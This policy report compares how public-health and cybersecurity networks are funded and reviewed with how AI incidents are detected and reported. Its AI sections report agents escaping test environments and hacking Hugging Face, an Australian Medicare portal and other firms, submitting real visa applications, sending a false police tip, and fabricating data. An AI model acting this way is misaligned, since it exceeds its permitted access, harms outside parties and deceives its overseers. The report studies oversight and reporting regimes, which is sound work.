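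CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract by early 2026. The board learned on 21 January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the extension was due to end. The programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now appears to have its own protected budget line, according to CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

MITRE has refused to show the contract to a board member who asked for it at several meetings, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request went unanswered. Outsiders therefore can't check how long the new arrangement lasts or how easily CISA could end it.

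Some members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law, according to DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026). Officials replied that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, as DiMolfetta reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). A law would make the programme harder to abandon, but Congress would still have to fund it.

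### WHO without the United States

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump announced it. The government's statement, CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), attributes the withdrawal to WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its members.

The United States left the WHO owing $278 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The WHO maintains that the withdrawal isn't complete until the dues are paid. It lost more in voluntary funding than in dues. The United States had contributed $1.284 billion in 2022 and 2023, and Health Policy Watch's *Member States To Discuss US Withdrawal From WHO* reports that it had committed another $490.3 million in voluntary gifts for the next two years.

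Other governments were cutting aid too. In March 2025 WHO's leaders proposed reducing the 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to a memo described in Fidelity's *WHO proposing to cut jobs and slash budget by a fifth*. The smaller budget was still $1.06 billion short that November, according to a Reuters story in Shepparton News.

WHO had 9,401 staff in January 2025 and expected to lose 2,371 of them, a quarter of the total, by the middle of 2026. Devex's *WHO to lose nearly 2,400 jobs by mid-2026* reports that slightly more than half of them would lose their jobs and the rest would leave through retirement and other ordinary departures. These figures omit consultants. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Cutting Up To 28% Of Staff By June 2026* found a small department with four staff posts and nearly 20 consultants, so the official count doesn't reliably show how many people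 do the work.

The cuts quickly affected surveillance. WHO's *Results Report 2024-2025* describes reductions in laboratory support, training and field deployments, and says 66 percent of countries reported disruptions to surveillance. WHO has an interest in showing that cuts do harm, but it has also tried to reassure people. In September 2026 Tedros denied that WHO was in crisis or faced a new wave of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

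The Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that the United States would also lose its place in the global network that shares influenza samples for designing each year's vaccines. But American officials still notified WHO of bird flu in dairy workers that autumn.

### A third of CISA's staff

CISA lost almost 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, between January 2025 and August 2026. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that Democratic members of Congress asked the auditors at GAO to find out how this had affected the agency's work. Companies and local officials had told a senator that CISA was slower to respond. Those complaints are plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect.

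One of the people who left, David Stern, had been the driving force behind a programme that warns organisations about ransomware. The contacts and experience a person builds up in such work are hard to pass on to a successor.

CISA is trying to hire again. It planned to recruit about 300 people, and in September about 250 candidates were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). But the president's 2027 budget proposed cutting another $700 million from the agency, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, 2026). A good candidate with other offers may not wait months for a job that might soon be cut.

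### How the funding designs held up

| Design | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Short contract | CVE until 2025 | CISA extended it hours before it expired |
| Short contract | Analysts for the NVD | It lapsed in February 2024 and a backlog built up |
| Assessed dues | WHO | The United States stopped paying |
| Voluntary gifts | WHO | American gifts ended and other donors cut back |
| Revolving fund | WHO's emergency fund | It was nearly empty after a busy year |
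| Protected budget line | CVE since 2026 | No interruption so far |
| Several independent hosts | Databases of software flaws | No host has yet had to replace CVE |

A short contract lets the sponsor regularly reconsider whether to stop paying for bad work, but funding can also lapse by accident at each renewal. If each yearly renewal has a 3 percent chance of failing, a 25-year programme has a 53 percent chance of at least one lapse.

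WHO dues have held up better than voluntary donations in some countries. Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts funding for global health and crisis preparedness while its WHO dues rise slightly, according to Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*. China has become the largest payer of dues, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) notes that its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025. Donors also tend to earmark donations for particular diseases, so WHO can't easily use them for general surveillance. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues, then less than a fifth of its budget, towards half of the core budget by 2030–31, but no formula for dues can make a government pay if it is willing to leave.

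WHO can release up to $500,000 within a day from its Contingency Fund for Emergencies, and donors are supposed to refill the fund afterwards. The fund paid out $82 million in 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025 it was down to $19.5 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *Grim Warning Of Dwindling Funds For Emergencies*. The $3.9 million that WHO released early in the 2026 Ebola response equalled a fifth of that balance. A revolving fund makes money available quickly, but it still depends on donors to refill it between emergencies.

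A protected budget line is still at risk if the agency that holds it weakens, and CISA is shrinking. A programme is also safer with several sponsors. If either of two sponsors could keep it running alone, and each had an independent 3 percent chance of failing every year, the chance of both failing in the same year at some point in 25 years would be about 2 percent. Sponsors' failures are seldom that independent, though, as WHO found when several donors cut aid at once. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CyberScoop that he wants many governments and companies to fund a single catalogue of software flaws, so that flaws don't get conflicting numbers.

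Membership dues or a protected budget line seem to be the better way to pay permanent staff, with a reserve for sudden demands. None of these protects a network if its main sponsor turns against it. In that case, only a second host that can already do the work helps much.

### Can a score predict readiness?

Money and staff don't guarantee that a network works, so governments also try to measure readiness. Under the International Health Regulations, countries score themselves each year on 35 indicators, such as whether their laboratories can test for priority diseases. This costs little and covers nearly every country, but governments have a reason to score themselves generously.

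In a joint external evaluation, a country first scores itself from 1 to 5 on each indicator. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week, questions officials, inspects some sites and agrees on final scores with its hosts. The need for agreement helps the team get honest answers, though it may also make the scores more lenient. More than 100 countries have volunteered for an evaluation since 2016.

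The Global Health Security Index scores countries from public documents, so it doesn't need their governments' permission. Researchers at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University scored 195 countries, and in October 2019 they ranked the United States first, with 83.5 points out of 100. Canada came fifth, although GPHIN, its outbreak-warning network, had stopped issuing alerts five months earlier. Its ranking illustrates how little public documents can show about whether a system is in use.

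COVID-19 was an early test of the index, which seemed to predict countries' outcomes poorly. More than a million Americans died, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had one of the lowest death rates in the world. In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues found that neither the index nor external evaluation scores correlated with countries' deaths or speed of detection.

Crude death counts can be very misleading here. Suppose the disease kills 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of everyone else. A well-prepared country, where a fifth of people are over 65, keeps infections to 10 percent of the population. A poorly prepared one, where only 3 percent are over 65, lets 20 percent catch the disease and records a quarter of its deaths:

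| Per million people | Well prepared | Poorly prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Actual deaths | 1,080 | 494 |
| Recorded deaths | 1,080 | 124 |

The better-prepared country halved its infections and still appears to have done almost nine times worse.

In a 2023 study, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for age and under-reporting using estimates of excess mortality, meaning all deaths above the normal level. After these corrections, countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality. Several of the researchers had helped build the index, so they had a stake in the result, but the corrections are reasonable.

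A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* also adjusted for age and unrecorded infections, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better. The two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain part of the conflict. Rich countries have better hospitals as well as higher scores, so even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that preparation saved lives.

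The scores are probably most useful as a list of what a country lacks. They can't show whether its leaders will use what it has. WHO's own results for 2024 and 2025 show a similar gap, as it met 86 percent of its targets for preparing countries but only 38 percent of those for detecting and responding to emergencies.

### What exercises find

Exercises make people use their plans. Cyber Storm, which the US government has run about every two years since 2006, simulates a large cyberattack. In the ninth round, in April 2024, more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations spent three days at their normal workplaces responding to an invented group called the NS9 Snakes. In the scenario, which focused on food and agriculture, the group broke into cloud services, which are computers that companies rent over the internet.

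The faults they found were mostly mundane. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports that some organisations lost their main means of communication and had no documented backup. Others didn't know whom to call. Most had never looked closely at what their contracts required cloud companies to do during an attack. Those companies received far fewer calls for help than the organisers expected. Participants also poorly understood how federal agencies would coordinate.

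People can fix most of these problems cheaply once they know about them. But participants know an exercise is under way, so it tests how they respond more than whether they would notice an attack. Planted test signals are a better way to test whether they would notice.

Exercises also achieve little if nobody acts on the results. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation in which a new influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Agencies disagreed about who was in charge, and states struggled to get supplies. Both problems returned with COVID-19 a few months later. Britain had longer to act on its 2016 exercise, Cygnus, which found that the country couldn't cope with a severe influenza pandemic, but the government had carried out only some of the 22 recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

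### Independent review after a failure

An outside review of a real failure tests things that exercises can't. The United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to carry out such reviews, modelled on the board that investigates air accidents. Its members were officials and private experts. It couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and it had to manage conflicts of interest because some members worked for technology companies.

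The board published three reports. In the first, on the Log4j flaw, it warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The second examined Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers who broke into large companies, often by tricking staff or telephone operators.

The third, released in April 2024, was the most critical. It examined how Chinese spies had read the email of senior American officials in 2023 after obtaining a Microsoft signing key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In the Cyber Storm report, CISA drew on the board's advice about managing digital identities.

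In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, saying it was ending a misuse of resources. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies' networks, and it never published its findings.

WHO's equivalent, an independent oversight committee for its emergencies programme, has lasted longer. It has existed since 2016 and has reported every year to the World Health Assembly since 2018. Its reports go through the Director-General, whose programme it examines, and governments can ignore them. In May 2026 the Assembly only "noted" the latest report (WHO, 2026), even though *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that the documents before the Assembly showed fragmented emergency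 work.

Aviation investigators have more protection than the cyber board had. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s and gave it the power to demand evidence. The cyber board was created by presidential order, and the department that appointed its members could dismiss them in a day.

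## How AI incidents are detected and reported in 2026

AI has no standing network comparable to GOARN or the CVE programme. In 2026 the companies that build AI models mostly decided for themselves which incidents to report, whom to tell and when. The best-known cases involved AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In each case an agent did something its operator hadn't asked for, on someone else's computer system.

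Four dates show how well each case was handled: when the incident happened, when someone detected it, when the people affected learned of it, and when the public did.

### Hugging Face, July

In July, models that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) dates the activity to 9–13 July and counts about 17,600 separate actions. The models spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems.

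Hugging Face was the first to notice that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

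OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own models were behind the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI was affected, according to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced an attack on one of their internal systems. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its models were the intruders. It announced this on 21 July, 12 days after the first recorded action in the attack.

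There had been earlier warnings. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, agents used an internal software store to communicate with one another in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Agents were therefore getting around the limits on their test environments weeks before they reached another company.

Hugging Face's first notice was useful although incomplete. The company said it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers. It added a detailed timeline on 27 July and corrected its account of other organisations' part in the incident on 30 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Computer security laws that require reporting in stages produce much the same sequence.

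### Australia's Medicare portal, June to September

The second case came to light much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

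On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, about a "security vulnerability", using an address that receives tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day, and they found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

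Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made OpenAI's breach of the Australian healthcare system public at the UN General Assembly on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

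OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, so the direct harm was probably small. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

OpenAI caused most, but not all, of the delay. It either had no equivalent of a national focal point to call about an AI incident or did not look for one, and its wording made a break-in look like an ordinary vulnerability report.

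### Gemini and Claude

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta say that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. They give no exact dates and do not say who first noticed the hacking. When one company builds a model and another tests it, each may expect the other to report what goes wrong.

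Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes two of several cases that Anthropic published on 9 October. In May and August, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. It couldn't load the copy, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

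In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months.

| Incident | First to notice | Occurrence to detection | Detection to notice | Occurrence to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | 4–6 days | None needed | 7 days (victim), 12 days (OpenAI) |
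| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 96 days |
| Gemini intrusions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About two months or more |
| Visa forms | Probably Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Over four months for the first |
| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | About two months | Up to two weeks | 10–14 weeks |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within the seven days allowed by the 7-1-7 standard for outbreaks. In Australia, OpenAI missed both the seven-day target for detection and the one-day target for notification by a wide margin.

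A developer should find its own agents' misbehaviour more easily than a victim can, because it can record everything the agents do. But the number of runs makes misbehaviour hard to pick out. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless runs would raise about a million false alarms for every billion runs. This may be why OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking back rather than as it happened. The table leaves out any incident that nobody has found or disclosed, so the typical delay could be longer than it shows.

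### What the law requires

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will set a shorter main deadline of 72 hours.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
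| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| AI Act, EU | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Yes |

Shorter deadlines make no difference to incidents that fall outside the definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach was below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

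The wording of SB 53 makes that answer easy to understand. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

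A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The agents escaped OpenAI's controls, which looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt. The fourth kind is the closest fit, but it doesn't cover deception in a test designed to bring it out, and officials would also have to show that the breach made a catastrophe materially more likely.

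This list has the same weakness as the old list of reportable diseases. Lawmakers wrote it with very large disasters in mind, but the first real incidents were smaller and of a different kind. The high threshold spares officials many trivial reports, but it also means that the state learns of a dangerous pattern only after somebody has been hurt or a model has nearly caused a catastrophe.

No federal law clearly requires companies to report these breakouts. The main American law against hacking doesn't fit them well either, because it requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without permission. When an agent acts by itself, it is hard to say who intended the access.

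### The European dispute

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the office.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On a narrow reading, a break-in at a company that hosts AI models doesn't qualify. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Officials could also argue that the break-in infringed customers' rights by exposing their private data, but that would depend on what data the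 agents reached.

The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. The legal uncertainty matters because a company with no duty to report could argue that it can't be punished for an incomplete report. A finding against OpenAI on this point would probably settle the definition in practice, but a finding in its favor might discourage other companies from reporting doubtful cases.

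Even a clear duty would leave gaps. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. OpenAI voluntarily allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI finds that the limited scope of such investigations left important questions unanswered.

### The American guidance of October 2026

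In mid-October three US agencies published guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents. The document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), uses "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. It sets out ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
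| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with the people affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

Much of the advice on preparation is standard computer security. Companies should give an agent only the access its task needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway and be able to stop it quickly. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls. This assumption fits what happened at OpenAI fairly well, though it would once have seemed too cautious. Other advice fits the Medicare case, such as setting up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents and running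 drills that include the reporting stage.

The definitions may matter more than the practices. A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's stated or implied limits. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies don't treat the attack as the primary cause of a control incident.

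An ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, such as a hospital's server, while a control incident is defined by its source, the AI system. The Medicare breach was both kinds of incident. The visa applications involved no hacking, but Hoefer considers them much like the control incidents in the guidance, because the model went from a practice task into a real government process. An unauthorised payment or the movement of a machine could also count as a control incident.

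A control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The exchange of messages between agents through OpenAI's software store in May could therefore qualify, although no American state law would have required a report. A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

The agencies haven't explained the scope consistently. A press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance would count a breakout that stayed inside a company's own test systems. A company that relied on the press release might not report such a breakout.

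"Significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies want companies to score the severity of incidents, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, developers may disagree about whether the same action is significant.

The practices are voluntary. NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt them, but nobody can fine a company that ignores them. They apply mainly to training and testing, where the OpenAI incidents happened. The agencies say only that the practices "may" apply to companies that use finished agents.

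### A White House demand without a procedure

The White House has asked for more than the guidance does. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The three agencies published their guidance the day after that meeting.

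In early November Hoefer said the government was still building this system. The task force had in mind a wider range of incidents than the guidance covers, including hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules. Without a named office, a form or a definition of "immediately", companies trying to comply have to guess whom to tell and how much they should know first. There is also no obvious penalty for failing to comply.

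NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's plans include revising its general guidelines for responding to incidents and clarifying what developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users must each do. The history of bird flu in dairy cattle suggests that these responsibilities are worth settling before a serious incident.

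### OpenAI's own reporting scheme

On 16 September OpenAI announced a procedure for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
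| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, possibly with a preliminary notice first |

Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI says the scheme favours openness even when an incident's importance is uncertain.

The company published six cases with the announcement. In one, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In another, a model searched for other people's leaked access keys and then made up earnings data it couldn't find. The oldest case dated from the previous October, so the public heard about it about 11 months later. All six seem less serious than the breaches, and an outsider would almost never see signals like these.

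The scheme has no fixed deadline for the cases that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI expects complex cases that involve third parties to go on the slowest track. The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had recorded it at least five weeks earlier.

There was good reason not to publish it that day, since Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only on 15 September and a public account could have helped other intruders. But secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell the agency privately. A voluntary scheme also lets the company decide what counts as an incident and which track it belongs on. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the company acted voluntarily because the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

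### Databases built from news stories

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with event-based surveillance, as health agencies did for outbreaks. The AI Incident Database collects news stories and other public reports that volunteers and editors submit, and groups the reports on each incident under one number. By September 2026, the highest incident number was 1697. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that draws on the news.

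Both give the public a record that companies can't edit. But they have no equivalent of WHO's power to request verification, so a report that a company ignores may stay unconfirmed.

The AI Incident Database also contains very different kinds of incidents. In September 2026, its front page included entries about a medical note-taking program that invented a patient's drug use, a man accused of making sexual images of women, and police officers who used a licence-plate reader to follow women they knew. In some cases the AI system failed, and in others it worked as designed for someone with bad intentions. Control incidents at AI companies are a small and unusual part of such a collection.

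Entries can also be added years after the event. One concerned a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local television station had reported in October 2022. Anyone who counted entries by the date they were added would see that case as part of a rise in 2026.

### Testing a database against compulsory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a database can reveal. It used self-driving cars as the test case because better figures exist for them. Companies that test these cars in California must report every collision within ten days and must state how many miles their cars drove.

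The researchers defined six phases that a type of incident can go through, based on how health agencies describe epidemics: no known cases, rare cases, rapid growth, a steady high level, a steady level reduced by safety measures, and rare cases under control. They then assigned a phase to each month using the database, and did the same using the compulsory reports, with the same statistical rules for both.

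The two sources agreed in 15.3 percent of 85 months. Two unrelated series with the same mix of phases would have agreed in 9.7 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares these figures:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

This gives a kappa of (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The database therefore contained almost no information about the phase.

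Much of the disagreement arose because the database recorded no incidents in 46 of the months, while companies reported at least one collision in every month. In the other 39 months, the two sources agreed only 13 times. Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, since shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation.

The result comes from one industry with few recorded incidents, and the borders between phases depend partly on judgement. The paper's dates for the comparison also cover 74 months rather than 85. These limitations do not make it likely that the database would do much better with AI agents, whose incidents are reported less completely and give journalists less to see than a damaged car does.

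Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can extract more from the same entries than a formula can. From reading the reports, they identified the main turning points as Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this was an easy test.

### Why more stories don't mean more risk

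The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents that become public

Suppose that in one year agents carry out a million tasks, 20 of them go badly wrong, and 10 percent of those failures reach the news. The database gains two entries. The next year agents carry out ten million tasks, the failure rate halves, and journalists take more interest, so 30 percent of failures reach the news. That year there are 100 failures, and the database gains 30 entries. Annual entries have risen fifteenfold and failures fivefold, even though each task is half as likely to go badly wrong.

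The figure needed depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to use an agent needs the failure rate, and a government planning how many investigators to employ needs the total, but the count of entries provides neither.

The AI Incident Database still attracts attention. It published a blog post that called fraud with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues note that four days later a headline in *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

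Incident rates can be calculated for self-driving cars because the miles driven are known. The number of recorded incidents stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for AI agents. AI companies could probably calculate one, since OpenAI knew how many runs it had searched when it found the Medicare breach.

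## Choosing which features an AI regime should copy

Several organisations have proposed AI incident regimes that borrow from aviation, health or computer security. They agree that today's laws miss too much, but disagree about who should report, which events count and what protection a company should get for being candid.

### The main proposals

In September 2026 GovAI recommended seven changes to the incident laws in American states and the EU:

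1. Make developers report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover events during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which are promises of limited or no punishment for those who promptly report their own failures.
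7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and journalists, watchdogs and the public would have their own channel. CSET argues that each channel is inadequate alone. In health care, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

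In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a stricter system for the most extreme dangers. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. If an amateur then does so with the model's help, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if nobody was harmed. The agency could contain the incident, examine the model and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

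The industry's own proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies drafted it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would report incidents confidentially, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the alliance behind it has more than 120 members. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, as Cybersecurity Dive points out, although their models caused most of the best-known incidents of 2026.

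| Proposal | Who reports | Compulsory? | Which events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Frontier developers | Yes | Incidents and near misses, including those in testing |
| CSET | Companies, individuals and the public | For some incidents | AI harms of many kinds |
| Ortega | Developers of released frontier models | Yes | Anything that weakens a safety claim |
| SAFE | Members of the exchange | By agreement | Unauthorised access, leaks of confidential data and some near misses |

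The Hugging Face breach is a good test of these proposals. Ortega's regime would probably not have covered the breach, because it applies to models after public release and the breach happened during an internal test. SAFE would have covered it if OpenAI had been a member. GovAI's changes would have required OpenAI to report it.

A weakness of Ortega's definition is that developers write the safety claims themselves, so a developer that claims less has less to report. A government would have to set the minimum claims.

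*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that any regime aimed at frontier developers is too narrow. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer may never learn what goes wrong. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm that used open-weight models to adapt its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to everyone in the deployment chain and judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting rather than by the computing power used to train its model.

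The gap is real, but the proposed change could increase the number of organisations required to report from a handful to many thousands. Hospitals, banks and power companies would be a manageable first group, since many already have to report computer incidents and could report AI agent failures on the same form.

### A test for reportable events, with staged deadlines

California's list of harms failed in 2026 much as the old list of diseases had failed with AIDS. Arnold and Llerena (2026) identify a further fault in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Deciding whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable required knowing whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It makes little sense to require these answers before a report, because officials need the report to find them. Arnold and Llerena would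 require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's view of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a failed safeguard.

Experience with computer security gives some reason for caution about mandatory reporting. Four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the American cyber reporting law, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can discourage reporting or swamp officials with poor data. They would start by requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and keep other reporting voluntary.

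California already requires reporting for a narrow class of incidents, but none of the 2026 breakouts clearly fell within it, so a broader test seems better. The International Health Regulations can leave "serious" undefined partly because nobody fines a government for misreading the word. Companies that could be fined need published examples of what counts as serious, and regulators should penalize them only for hiding clear cases.

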